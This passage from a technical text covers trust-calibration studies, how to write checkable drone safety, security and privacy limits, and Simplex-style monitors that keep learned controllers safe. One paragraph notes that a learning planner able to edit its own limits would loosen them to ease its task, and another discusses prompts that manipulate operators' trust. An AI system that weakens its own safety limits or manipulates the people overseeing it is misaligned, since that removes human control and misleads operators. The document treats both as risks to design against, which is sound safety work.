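The methods described so far treat every operator alike. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried giving help only when a person's trust in the AI was very high or very low. Members of the public each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

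Trust did affect the doctors' decisions. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI give arguments against its own advice when participants' trust was high and for it when their trust was low. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance, presumably because extra time gives a distrustful person no new reason to accept the advice. Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

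Two problems make this method hard to use at work. First, people had to report their trust after every decision, and the researchers could not infer it accurately enough from behaviour. Second, the method responds only to how much people trust the AI, regardless of how reliable it is. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time or less, so very high trust in it was usually a mistake. But in calm air the drone's planner is right 98% of the time, so arguing against it whenever the operator trusted it would mostly create doubt about good segments.

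### CRiDiT, step by step

The obvious improvement is to compare the operator's trust with an estimate of how trustworthy the component currently is. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026, *CRiDiT*) built a test system that does this for a chatbot by repeating five steps.

1. The software estimates the chatbot's trustworthiness, M, from 0 to 1. Each piece of evidence divides a total weight of 1 between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided", and M is the weight on "trustworthy" plus half the undecided weight. At the start this is 0.85 + ½ × 0.15, or 0.925. When new evidence contradicts old, the software shares the conflicting weight between both verdicts, so that a good record does not drown out a serious fault.
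2. It estimates the person's trust, H, on the same scale. Whether the person accepted the last response counts for about 85% of this, and the person's own ratings for the rest.
3. It calculates the gap, H − M. A positive gap means over-trust and a negative one under-trust.
4. It compares the size of the gap with a threshold, which was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring.
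5. If the gap is larger, it shows a fixed message and may instruct the chatbot to correct or explain its answer. The message for over-trust was "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes."

Fifteen people used the system, five for each kind of task, over 144 logged steps. Part of one session, in which a participant without legal training did legal tasks, shows the estimates in use.

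| Step | Event | M | H | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session starts | 0.93 | 0.66 | −0.27 |
| 3 | Answers get worse | 0.73 | 0.66 | −0.07 |
| 4 | Participant's trust rises | 0.73 | 0.88 | +0.15 |
| 5 | Answers get worse again | 0.49 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| 6 | Participant notices | 0.49 | 0.65 | +0.16 |
| 8 | Chatbot corrects its answer | 0.73 | 0.70 | −0.04 |

Part of the largest gap comes from timing, because M fell before the participant had seen the bad answer and H could only change at the next step.

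Across all sessions, the chatbot's output got worse 25 times, and participants did not revise their trust in 16 of these cases. The fixed warning had little effect when it appeared alone during over-trust, leaving trust unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. Extra explanations during over-trust were counterproductive, raising trust in three of four cases and narrowing the gap in only one. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases, but they did so by improving the answer, which raised M, and in three of the six the person's trust rose as well. No remedy in the system reliably lowered people's trust in a bad answer.

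A hidden researcher planted the faults, scored the evidence behind M and chose when to intervene, so the results cannot show what caused each change. They still reveal design problems that a larger trial would have shared. Ding and colleagues took the starting value of M from the language model's score on a general knowledge test, which put all 15 people in "under-trust" before they had asked anything. The gap exceeded the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps, and an operator warned that often would soon ignore the warnings. Legal tasks carried the highest risk and so had the strictest threshold, but they triggered the fewest interventions because their gaps happened to be smaller.

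The drone company could avoid the first problem by taking M from its test record and H from the operator's own forecasts. A fixed threshold on the gap between them would still be a poor trigger for warnings. Accepting is better than replanning only above 95%, so a prompt is useful when the operator's estimate and the component's record fall on opposite sides of that cost threshold. The size of the gap matters much less. Suppose an operator expects 90% in gusts, where the record is 74%. The gap of 0.16 would set off a warning, although the operator should already be replanning. If the same operator expects 94% in calm air, where the record is 98%, the gap of −0.04 would not set off a warning. Yet the operator would replan every calm segment at a cost of 1 unit, when accepting costs 0.4 on average.

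### Learning from outcomes with a contextual bandit

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a way to calibrate trust without considering the operator's state of mind. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the results of its choices which option suits which circumstances. The bandit predicts the best answer from the facts of a case and the opinions of the person and the AI. It then marks each opinion that matches its prediction as one to trust and any other as one to distrust.

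One version, LinUCB, gives every possible answer a score:

score = θ·x + √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The list x holds the facts and opinions, and θ holds the weights the algorithm has learned for that answer, so the first term is the expected reward. The matrix A summarises the cases in which the algorithm has already tried the answer. The second term is large when the present case is unlike those cases, which makes the algorithm more likely to try answers it has little data on.

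Henrique and Santos ran three such algorithms on records from earlier experiments about speed dating, the release of defendants before trial, and colonoscopies. The best algorithm for each earned about 50% more reward than people had with their AI on speed dating, 14% to 18% more on defendants, and 31% more on colonoscopies. In the colonoscopy data, 21 doctors had classified lesions with an AI's help. Their rewards correspond to an accuracy of about 85%, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 96% for the best bandit algorithm.

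These figures show what people might gain if they followed the indicator perfectly, but no one has used it yet. A different algorithm was best for each set of records, and one of the three did worse on the colonoscopies than the doctors had without any AI. The same 504 lesions appeared about 17 times each on average, so the algorithm may partly have learned to recognise particular lesions.

The bandit has the advantage over CRiDiT of learning from results, and it advises on each decision. But it needs prompt, accurate feedback on whether each decision was right, which the drone company often cannot provide until someone has reviewed the images. Trying unfamiliar answers is harmless when the bandit is run on old records, but on a live drone it would mean recommending a route partly to see what happens. The indicator is also another learned component, so the operator would have to work out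 when to trust it too.

### An attention aid for fighter pilots

An operator doing a fast task may have no time to consider an argument about reliability, but where the operator looks still matters. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an aid for divided attention, a problem that Highland and colleagues had studied. A pilot neglects the mission by constantly watching the autonomous agent flying the aircraft, but may miss a dangerous manoeuvre by never checking on it.

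Pilots flew live combat manoeuvres while an autonomous agent appeared to control the aircraft, and they carried out other combat tasks with and without the aid. Smith and Schnell recorded the pilots' gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust. With the aid, the pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload.

Better performance with less effort is a good result, particularly in real flight. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because it is an improvement only if the agent deserved more trust than the pilots had been giving it. Since the agent was not really flying, the experiment could not fully test what happens when an agent makes a dangerous mistake.

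Work on attention and behaviour may still be more useful than work on attitudes. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that when reported trust falls, reliance does not always fall by the same amount. Only one of the six had deliberately exposed people to AI errors, so the evidence is limited, but it agrees with the earlier finding that trust ratings only partly predict what people do.

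### Whether prompts manipulate operators

Some of these methods choose what to tell people for its effect on them. Srinivasan and Thomason's AI gave distrustful users only reasons to accept its advice and trusting users only reasons to reject it. CRiDiT's message for under-trust included "You can rely on it to improve efficiency." Because of the badly chosen starting value, its rules called for that reassurance before any participant had seen an answer. A critic can fairly call this manipulation, since the message depended on the person's state of mind and not on the quality of the work.

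Suppliers also have a reason to favour prompts that increase use. Gor and colleagues warn that others could misuse their findings on under-reliance to encourage blind trust. Fike and colleagues argue that designers should aim to calibrate trust, because maximising it makes over-reliance worse.

Prompts meant to change an operator's trust are usually defended on the grounds that every display influences people, even a blank one, and that operators want to avoid mistakes. This is a good reply to the claim that all prompting is wrong, but it does not justify every prompt. A reasonable test is whether the prompt would still work if the operator knew exactly why it had appeared. "Gusts at the pylon; the planner was right in 74 of 100 such segments" passes, because it gives the operator evidence and leaves the decision open. "You can rely on it" fails, because it stops being persuasive once the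 operator learns that a low trust score triggered it.

The company can guard against the rest by publishing the rule that triggers prompts, applying it to both under-reliance and over-reliance, and not letting the supplier set it alone. It should also tell operators if the system estimates their trust and let them see the estimate, because a pilot who learns that a hidden score has been changing the display will have good reason to distrust everything on it.

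### Choosing a method

The time an operator has to respond rules out most options. An operator with a few seconds cannot read an explanation or give their own answer before seeing the component's. The company therefore has to decide in advance which conditions the component should handle, train operators on those conditions, and make it obvious when conditions change. With a minute or more, evidence the operator can check becomes useful.

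Higher stakes justify more steps that make operators think before they decide, but only where the decision is in doubt. Forcing operators to think about every case annoys them and wastes their attention on cases the component nearly always gets right.

In the trivia matches, some of the strongest teams ignored good advice, and some of the weakest followed bad advice. Experts can benefit from giving their own answer before they see the AI's, but they need protection from an AI that confirms their mistakes. Novices may have no useful first answer to give, and they gain more from simple rules about when to hand a case to someone else.

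| Situation | Worth trying first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to decide | Rules for each condition, learned in training; cues that direct attention | Rules go out of date after an update |
| Time to check, high stakes, expert operator | Judge first, then show evidence that is quick to verify | Agreement between operator and AI hides a shared error |
| Time to check, high stakes, novice operator | Failure patterns, and a second person for doubtful cases | The novice spots the problem but cannot solve it |
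| Many decisions, low stakes | Accept or reject by condition, with occasional checks | Operators stop noticing errors |
| Outcomes known quickly and accurately | An indicator that learns from results, tried first on old records | Operators trust the indicator too much |

The drone operator has time to check, and bad segments have serious consequences. Training should show the planner's record in calm air and in gusts, with examples of good and bad segments. During the shift, the screen should show the wind at the drone and the planner's record in that wind, and require the operator to confirm the wind condition before the planner's proposal appears. A general warning that the planner can make mistakes would add nothing.

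## Writing safety, security and policy limits that can be checked

"Keep a safe distance from the line" is a sensible instruction for a human pilot, but software cannot check it until someone decides what distance is safe, how the drone should measure its distance, and what it should do when it cannot.

### From a demand to a condition

Engineers can turn the demand into a checkable limit in six steps. The numbers are again invented.

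1. **Identify the harm.** The drone touches a live conductor, or comes close enough for current to arc across the gap.
2. **Name the measurable quantities.** The drone calculates its distance from the nearest conductor, d, from its satellite position and a map of the line. The largest error expected in that figure is e. The smallest true distance the company allows is D.
3. **Write the condition.** At every moment t of the flight, d(t) − e ≥ D.
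4. **State the assumptions.** The company sets D at 5 metres and e at 1.5 metres. The figure for e assumes a good satellite signal, an up-to-date map, and wind too light to swing the conductors far.
5. **Assign an owner.** The head of electrical safety sets D and e, and nobody else may change them.
6. **Say what happens when the condition cannot be met.** The drone flies directly away from the line on a compass heading stored before take-off, then waits for the operator.

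The calculated distance must therefore be at least 6.5 metres. A figure of 6.2 metres fails the check, even though the drone is probably more than 5 metres away, because the true distance could be as little as 4.7 metres. The protective layer that enforces the limit has to add the distance the drone needs to stop.

The last step also covers a lost satellite signal. The error may then exceed 1.5 metres, so the software can no longer determine whether the drone is far enough away and should treat the check as failed. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot had no such rule and kept steering by a position that no longer came from satellites.

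### Rules over time

Some limits concern the order of events. For security, the company wants to stop strangers from controlling the drone, so the drone must never carry out a command until it has verified that an authorised sender signed it. Engineers can write this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

¬execute(c) W verified(c)

Here c is a single command and ¬ means "not". W stands for "weak until", which requires the left side to stay true until the right side becomes true, or forever if the right side never does. The ordinary "until", written U, also requires the right side to become true eventually. With U, a stranger could break the rule just by sending an unsigned command, because the drone would never verify it.

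| Command | What the log shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Verified, then executed | Rule kept |
| 42 | Executed, then verified | Rule broken |
| 43 | Never verified, never executed | Rule kept |

Each command needs its own number. Otherwise an attacker could record a verified command and send it again later, and the rule would allow it.

The company can write the same kind of rule for training data: ¬train(b) W approved(b), where b is a batch of flight records and approval means a named engineer has checked its source. Cabrero-Daniel, Fazelidehkordi and Ratushniak warn in *Trustworthy “blackbox” Self-Adaptive Systems* that incorrect or unstable data can lead to safety-critical situations, especially when a model learns while in use. The rule keeps out data from unknown sources, but an authorised source can still supply bad data, so the company needs a separate check on the contents.

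The policy limit, "no filming over private gardens", could refer to where the drone is or to what it films. These can differ, since a drone above a road can film a garden with an angled camera, and a drone above a garden may film only the pylon. The limit is meant to protect residents' privacy, so it should apply to what the drone films. Whenever the camera is recording, the area in view must not overlap any garden on the company's map. This assumes that the map is current and that the drone has an accurate reading of its camera angle. If a garden would come into view, or the drone loses that reading, it stops recording, and a technician inspects that stretch from the ground. The company's privacy officer is responsible for this limit.

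### Hard limits, costs and running totals

These three are hard limits, which the planner may not break to save time or money. It can trade flight time, battery use and image sharpness against each other. The planner should first discard every route that breaks a hard limit and then choose the remaining route with the best balance of these three quantities.

If a breach counts as a large penalty, say 1,000 units, a planner that minimises the average penalty would accept a 0.1% chance of a breach to save a single unit elsewhere. It could then breach the limit about once in every 1,000 segments. A hard limit rules out this trade, but some risk remains because the assumptions behind the limit may fail. If every requirement is a hard limit, the planner may find no permissible route.

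Limits on single actions can also miss harm that builds up. Suppose each drone flight past a house takes 90 seconds. Residents don't mind a single pass, but they object to more than 10 minutes a week. Six passes take 9 minutes, and a seventh would bring the total to 10.5. To enforce a weekly limit, the software has to keep a running total of the time that all the company's drones spend flying past the house. Otherwise two drones could make six passes each without either exceeding the limit.

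### When limits conflict

Two limits conflict when no available action satisfies both. Suppose a gust pushes the drone towards the conductor and the only way out leads over a garden, where the drone needs its camera to avoid the trees. The drone breaks the distance limit if it stays and may break the filming limit if it leaves.

Sometimes better wording removes the conflict. The policy limit forbids recording, so the drone can steer by its camera without storing the images. If the camera cannot work without recording, the company must rank the limits, perhaps with safety first, then security, then policy. The software discards every action that breaks the safety limit on distance. It then discards those that break the security limit, and then those that break the policy limit, but skips either of these steps if it would leave no action. It chooses the cheapest remaining action. In this case,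 the drone flies over the garden and the company deletes the images afterwards. Auto-GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, also follows ranked principles.

When safety ranks above privacy, no amount of lost privacy can justify breaking the distance limit. This is more acceptable when the safety limit is a threshold, because once the calculated distance reaches 6.5 metres, extra distance no longer counts and the drone chooses its route by the privacy limit. The ranking would be unreasonable if safety meant "as far from the line as possible", because the drone would film any number of gardens to gain another metre.

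Putting safety above security can also create a weakness. If the drone accepted unsigned commands in an emergency, an attacker would only need to fake an emergency. The company can avoid this by designing the drone so that it never needs an outside command to escape from the line.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Some terms are hard to write as limits that can be checked. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers who have overtaken should move back "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Learners come to understand this through practice and examples. A self-driving car needs something it can calculate, such as a gap in metres, but any fixed gap will be wrong in some traffic.

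A well-known example is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the 2012 version, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing an opportunity to clarify the earlier text. The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons and those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the inspection drone even if the army flew it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

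The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper explaining that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human judgement means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not necessarily manual control. This flexibility is justified in practice because the crew of a ship under attack by many missiles at once may not have time to approve each shot. But testers cannot check a weapon against the word "appropriate" alone.

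The directive adds requirements that are easier to check. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. To check this, someone must first turn the commander's intentions into times and coordinates for each mission. Unless an exemption or waiver applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Anyone can check whether the officials signed, but the officials have to decide what counts as appropriate. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on development.

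In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the features that the draft would require:

- supervision by human operators;
- a way to intervene or stop the system;
- fail-safes that allow manual control;
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control;
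- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

Testers can check for most of these features. However, the draft also requires compliance with international law, which is at least as hard to formalise as "appropriate". A weapon can also have every listed feature without its operator exercising any real judgement, for example if the operator has only two seconds to use the stop button. Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

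Even real human judgement does not guarantee a good outcome. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same spot. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos argues that AI cannot replace human judgement in close ground combat, but that a system that flagged contradictions might have helped him. His experience supports the second claim better than the first, because he exercised judgement and was wrong.

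Testers can get closer to what the phrase means by using the test proposed above for Patriot operators, which counts how many mistaken engagements the operators stop in the time available. That count would not define "appropriate", so a named person still has to decide whether the result is good enough and record the reasons.

The directive may have changed, though not through the Senate text, which was only a committee draft. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. By law, it must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change. Anyone integrating such a weapon should check for a newer version and record which version each requirement comes from.

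### Keeping limits outside the part that adapts

A system that can change its own limits may loosen them because that makes its task easier. If the drone's planner could adjust D while learning to fly shorter routes, training would favour a smaller D because it would allow shorter routes. The planner therefore has to be able to read the limits but not change them. In the monitor–analyse–plan–execute loop, this means keeping them in a part of the shared knowledge that the loop cannot write to.

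The error bound, the maps, the list of authorised senders and the ranking of limits all need the same protection as D. For example, if a learned component estimated the position error and retraining cut that estimate from 1.5 metres to 0.5, the drone could fly a metre closer to the line without any change to D.

The authority to change the limits does too. The White House memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The drone company could put a similar clause in its contract with the planner's supplier. Its own staff will sometimes need to change a limit, for example when engineers raise the line's voltage, but they should do so through the limit's owner and tell the operators. Operators can then rely on the distance limit from week to week, even though the planner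 has changed, as long as the limit's assumptions hold and the protective layer works.

Limits on the adaptation itself need a fixed reference too. Suppose the company allows each weekly update to move the planner's average route up to 0.2 metres closer to the line than the previous version's. After ten updates the route could be 2 metres closer, although no single update broke the rule. The company should instead compare each update with the last version its engineers fully reviewed. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires new senior approval for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions or other listed features differ enough from the approved version's to fall outside the original approval.

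The Congressional Research Service says that any change to a weapon's operating state, including one caused by machine learning, requires new testing. Retesting is feasible for weekly updates, but a system that learns continuously would need almost continuous testing.

### What the list leaves out

A common objection is that no list of limits can be complete. The drone could obey all its limits and still frighten a horse, causing its rider to fall. It could also avoid filming gardens by hovering low over a busy road. The company could add a limit for each case it discovered, but there would always be others. The White House memorandum's definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", and nobody can list all of those conditions in advance.

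The objection is correct, but it is mainly an argument against relying on limits alone. Engineers can reduce the dangers that the limits miss by listing what the system may do instead of what it may not. The company would allow flights only in the wind, light and terrain in which it has tested the drone, and require the drone to withdraw in any others. This rules out many dangers that nobody has thought of, such as the effects of freezing rain on the camera. It would not protect the rider, though, because the person who chose which conditions to list did not think of horses.

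The operator therefore needs the authority to stop the drone for reasons that aren't on any list. Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues argue that people should be able to supervise and override a self-adapting system's decisions at all times. The authority to override helps only if the operator notices the danger in time, and complacency makes that less likely.

Records of failures and near misses help the company find missing limits before serious harm occurs. The Senate draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military systems. A report that the drone made a horse bolt would be reason enough to add a minimum distance from riders, even if nobody was hurt.

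## Keeping a learning controller within safety limits

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane launched over Nevada went into a spin and broke up during its descent, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. It had reached 5.2 times the speed of sound and an altitude of 266,000 feet (81 km), according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*. Its adaptive flight control system changed its own settings in flight. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with such a system.

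The main setting in the X-15's adaptive controller was the gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move to correct a given error. The surfaces need to move much further in thin air than in dense air, and the X-15 passed between the two within minutes. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, which meant the aircraft was on the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. The aircraft therefore responded to the pilot in nearly the same way at any speed or height where its control surfaces worked, and the designers did not need precise aerodynamic data in advance. But the system always operated close to instability, and on some flights the gain rose too far and the aircraft's motions grew instead of dying away.

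Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's electric motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. NASA (2015) reports that engineers had assumed the experiment was safe at any altitude because it had flown at lower altitudes without trouble. The aircraft drifted off its heading and began to spin. It came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the adaptive system began swinging the control surfaces back and forth to the limits of their travel. This kept the aircraft from pulling out of the dive, and after 17 seconds it began to break up.

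Nothing outside the adaptive system stopped the oscillation. The mechanism that should have kept it small was part of the same system, and only the pilot, Adams, could switch that system off. Barshi and colleagues conclude that he probably forgot to when he changed to manual control under an extremely high workload, and that switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation. His main attitude instrument was in a rarely used mode and did not show which mode was active. Ground controllers had seen signs of trouble since the first minute but did not abort the flight. They told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

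The adaptive system had worked well enough on 64 earlier flights. Pilots usually did not notice when its electronics failed, partly because the automatic gain compensated for the fault. Adaptation can therefore hide the evidence an operator needs to judge whether a system has a fault.

One response is to design a better adaptive controller. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the accident with a detailed model of the aircraft and its controller, and proposed an adaptive design that they could prove correct. Engineers can rarely prove as much about a large neural network. The alternative is to leave the learned controller unproven and add a simple external mechanism that can take over.

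### The Simplex architecture

This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit the idea to Lui Sha, a member of their group. Its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while the system was running. It has a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, a monitor, and a fallback controller simple enough to verify. The monitor and the fallback together form the protective layer. They repeat the same cycle many times a second:

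1. Sensors measure the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
2. The high-performance controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor calculates where that action could take the system before the next check.
4. If the fallback could still recover the system from there, the monitor allows the action. If not, it gives control to the fallback.
5. The fallback brings the system back to a safe state. The monitor returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is well clear of danger.

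The switching rule in step 4 depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback, if it took over immediately, would keep the system within its limits from then on and bring it to a stable state. This region is smaller than the set of states that satisfy the limits. For example, a drone 7 metres from a conductor, flying towards it at full speed, has not yet broken a 5-metre limit, but no controller can stop it from doing so.

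The system starts inside the recoverable region, and the monitor allows only actions that keep it there, so the fallback can always take over in time. This does not depend on how the high-performance controller works or how good it is. A badly trained network can waste time and trigger interventions, but it cannot take the system out of the region. The operator can therefore rely on the limits after every retraining, provided that the monitor, the fallback, the sensors and the calculated region are all sound.

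Engineers can seldom calculate the region exactly. If their estimate is too small, the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary, but if it is too large, the monitor may intervene too late for the system to recover.

### The drone's stopping distance

For the inspection drone, the fallback brakes to a hover. The distance limit from the previous section sets a boundary 6.5 metres from the conductor, measured by the drone's own calculated position. The monitor has to switch while the drone can still stop before that boundary:

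stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed towards the boundary, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the braking deceleration. Suppose the drone flies at its top speed of 8 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and has a delay of 0.25 seconds. It travels 2 metres during the delay and 8 metres while braking, so it needs 10 metres to stop. With a margin of 2 metres, the monitor switches when the drone is 12 metres from the boundary.

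Now suppose gusts reduce the braking to 3 m/s². The drone needs 12.7 metres to stop, so it overshoots the boundary by 0.7 metres. Its calculated distance from the conductor is 5.8 metres, but that figure can be wrong by 1.5 metres, so the true distance may be only 4.3 metres. That is below the company's 5-metre minimum, so the guarantee fails even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed.

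| Speed towards the line | Stopping distance, braking at 4 m/s² | Stopping distance, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 3.0 m | 3.7 m |
| 6 m/s | 6.0 m | 7.5 m |
| 7 m/s | 7.9 m | 9.9 m |
| 8 m/s | 10.0 m | 12.7 m |

The company could assume the weaker braking at all times and switch at 14.7 metres, but the monitor would then interrupt more flights in calm air. It could instead limit the drone to 7 m/s in gusts, which brings the stopping distance back below 10 metres and preserves the margin, but this requires measuring the wind at the drone reliably. Either way, the calculation depends on the drone's brakes and speed, not the planner, so retraining the planner does not change it.

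### A pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two systems with neural networks as their high-performance controllers. In each, the network and the protective layer ran on the same computer but in separate virtual machines, so that a fault or an attack on the network's side could not reach the safety software.

The first system balanced a pole on the end of a rotating arm. Its state, x, consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The researchers approximated the fallback's recoverable region with an ellipsoid:

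xᵀPx < 1

P is a matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The left side is a single number that is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor switched to the fallback when this number reached 1 and returned control to the network only after it fell below 0.1. After someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability, the fallback steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

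The wide gap between 1 and 0.1 prevents rapid switching. If the monitor returned control to the network as soon as the pole was back inside the ellipsoid, the network could push it out again, and the two controllers might alternate many times a second. The drone needs a similar gap. Its monitor might switch controllers 12 metres from the boundary and switch back at 20 metres, but only if the drone is no longer flying towards the boundary.

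The monitor also switched to the fallback if the network's answer arrived late, which was a risk because the controller had to act every 4 milliseconds and the slowest complete cycle took 3.976. Nesti and colleagues left one gap in the proof. The monitor checked the pole's current state, but strictly it should have predicted the next one, because a single bad action could in principle carry the pole beyond recovery. They skipped the prediction to save computing time and relied on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true region. When they varied the model's parameters by 5%, the fallback could recover every state they sampled on the ellipsoid's edge, though they acknowledge that sampling cannot prove it could recover all of them.

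The second system was a small rover driving a 20-metre course of corridors. Its monitor measured distance with a lidar, a laser sensor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it. After a stop, a person had to confirm before the network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The protective layer slowed the rover near the walls, and it still finished the course.

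The rover's safety depended on the learned part more than the architecture is supposed to allow. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so the researchers shrank the side zones to avoid constant false stops. They justified this partly by noting that the network could not command more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover did not crash, but one successful run does not show that the side zones are large enough at 2 m/s.

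### When the model is wrong

Every recoverable region comes from a model of the physical system. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of leaving something out of that model for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path along a pavement.

The researchers wanted a protective layer that was less cautious than usual. A region that is safe on every possible bend is small, because a robot that could recover on a left-hand bend may not be able to recover on a right-hand one. Before the robot drove, they therefore calculated a separate safe region for each range of curvature, which took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. While the robot drove, the monitor used only the regions for the bends just ahead. If several applied, the robot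 had to be inside all of them. This check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, in a control cycle of 50 milliseconds.

The system was tested by introducing faults into the steering commands and recording how far the robot strayed. The tests also varied how far ahead the monitor predicted the robot's position. The table gives the largest deviation in each set of tests, which used different paths.

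| Monitor's prediction | Simulation matching the model | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s ahead | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s ahead | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s ahead | – | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s ahead | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

When the simulated world matched the model, the robot stayed within 1 metre in all 4,000 runs, as the theory predicted. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by more than 11 metres. The model left out wheel slip and the time the motors take to respond, so the monitor switched too late. Predicting further ahead solved the problem in these tests, but the researchers chose the 0.75-second safety margin by experiment, and the mathematical proof does not cover it.

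Jäger and colleagues also gave the robot two fallback controllers, one that could recover from larger errors and a faster one to finish the recovery. In the matching simulation, this let the main controller stray slightly farther before the monitor intervened, 0.44 metres on average compared with 0.41 and 0.39 for the individual fallbacks. On the real robot, with a half-second prediction, the pair broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, while the single fallbacks never broke it in 86.

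Finally, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver drove the robot on an urban track. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path and needed about one brief intervention per run, excluding those at the start and end of the track. These results are encouraging, but three runs provide little evidence about rare failures.

More simulation does not always make up for a poor model. In its later review of the X-15 accident, NASA used describing functions, an old pencil-and-paper method for predicting when a control system will oscillate, to explain the motion that prevented recovery. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, said designers who relied only on simulation might have missed that motion.

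### Safety filters

A Simplex monitor either allows the learned controller's action or takes control away. A safety filter corrects the action instead, changing it as little as possible. Most filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is a number calculated from the state of the system. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter allows an action u only if

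dh/dt ≥ −γ × h(x)

The left side is how fast h would change under that action, and γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Far from the edge of the safe set, h is large and can fall quickly, but it can fall only slowly near the edge and cannot fall at all once it gets there. A system that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore stays there. If the proposed action fails the condition, the filter finds the closest action that satisfies it.

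For the drone, h can be the distance to the boundary minus the distance needed to brake, ignoring the delay and the margin to keep the example simple:

h = d − v² / (2a)

Working out dh/dt turns the condition into a minimum braking rate:

braking ≥ a × (1 − γh/v)

With v = 8 m/s, a = 4 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, the filter gives these results:

| Distance to the boundary | h | Least braking the filter allows |
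|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 8 m | None, but the drone may not speed up |
| 12 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 8 m | 0 m | 4 m/s², the drone's maximum |

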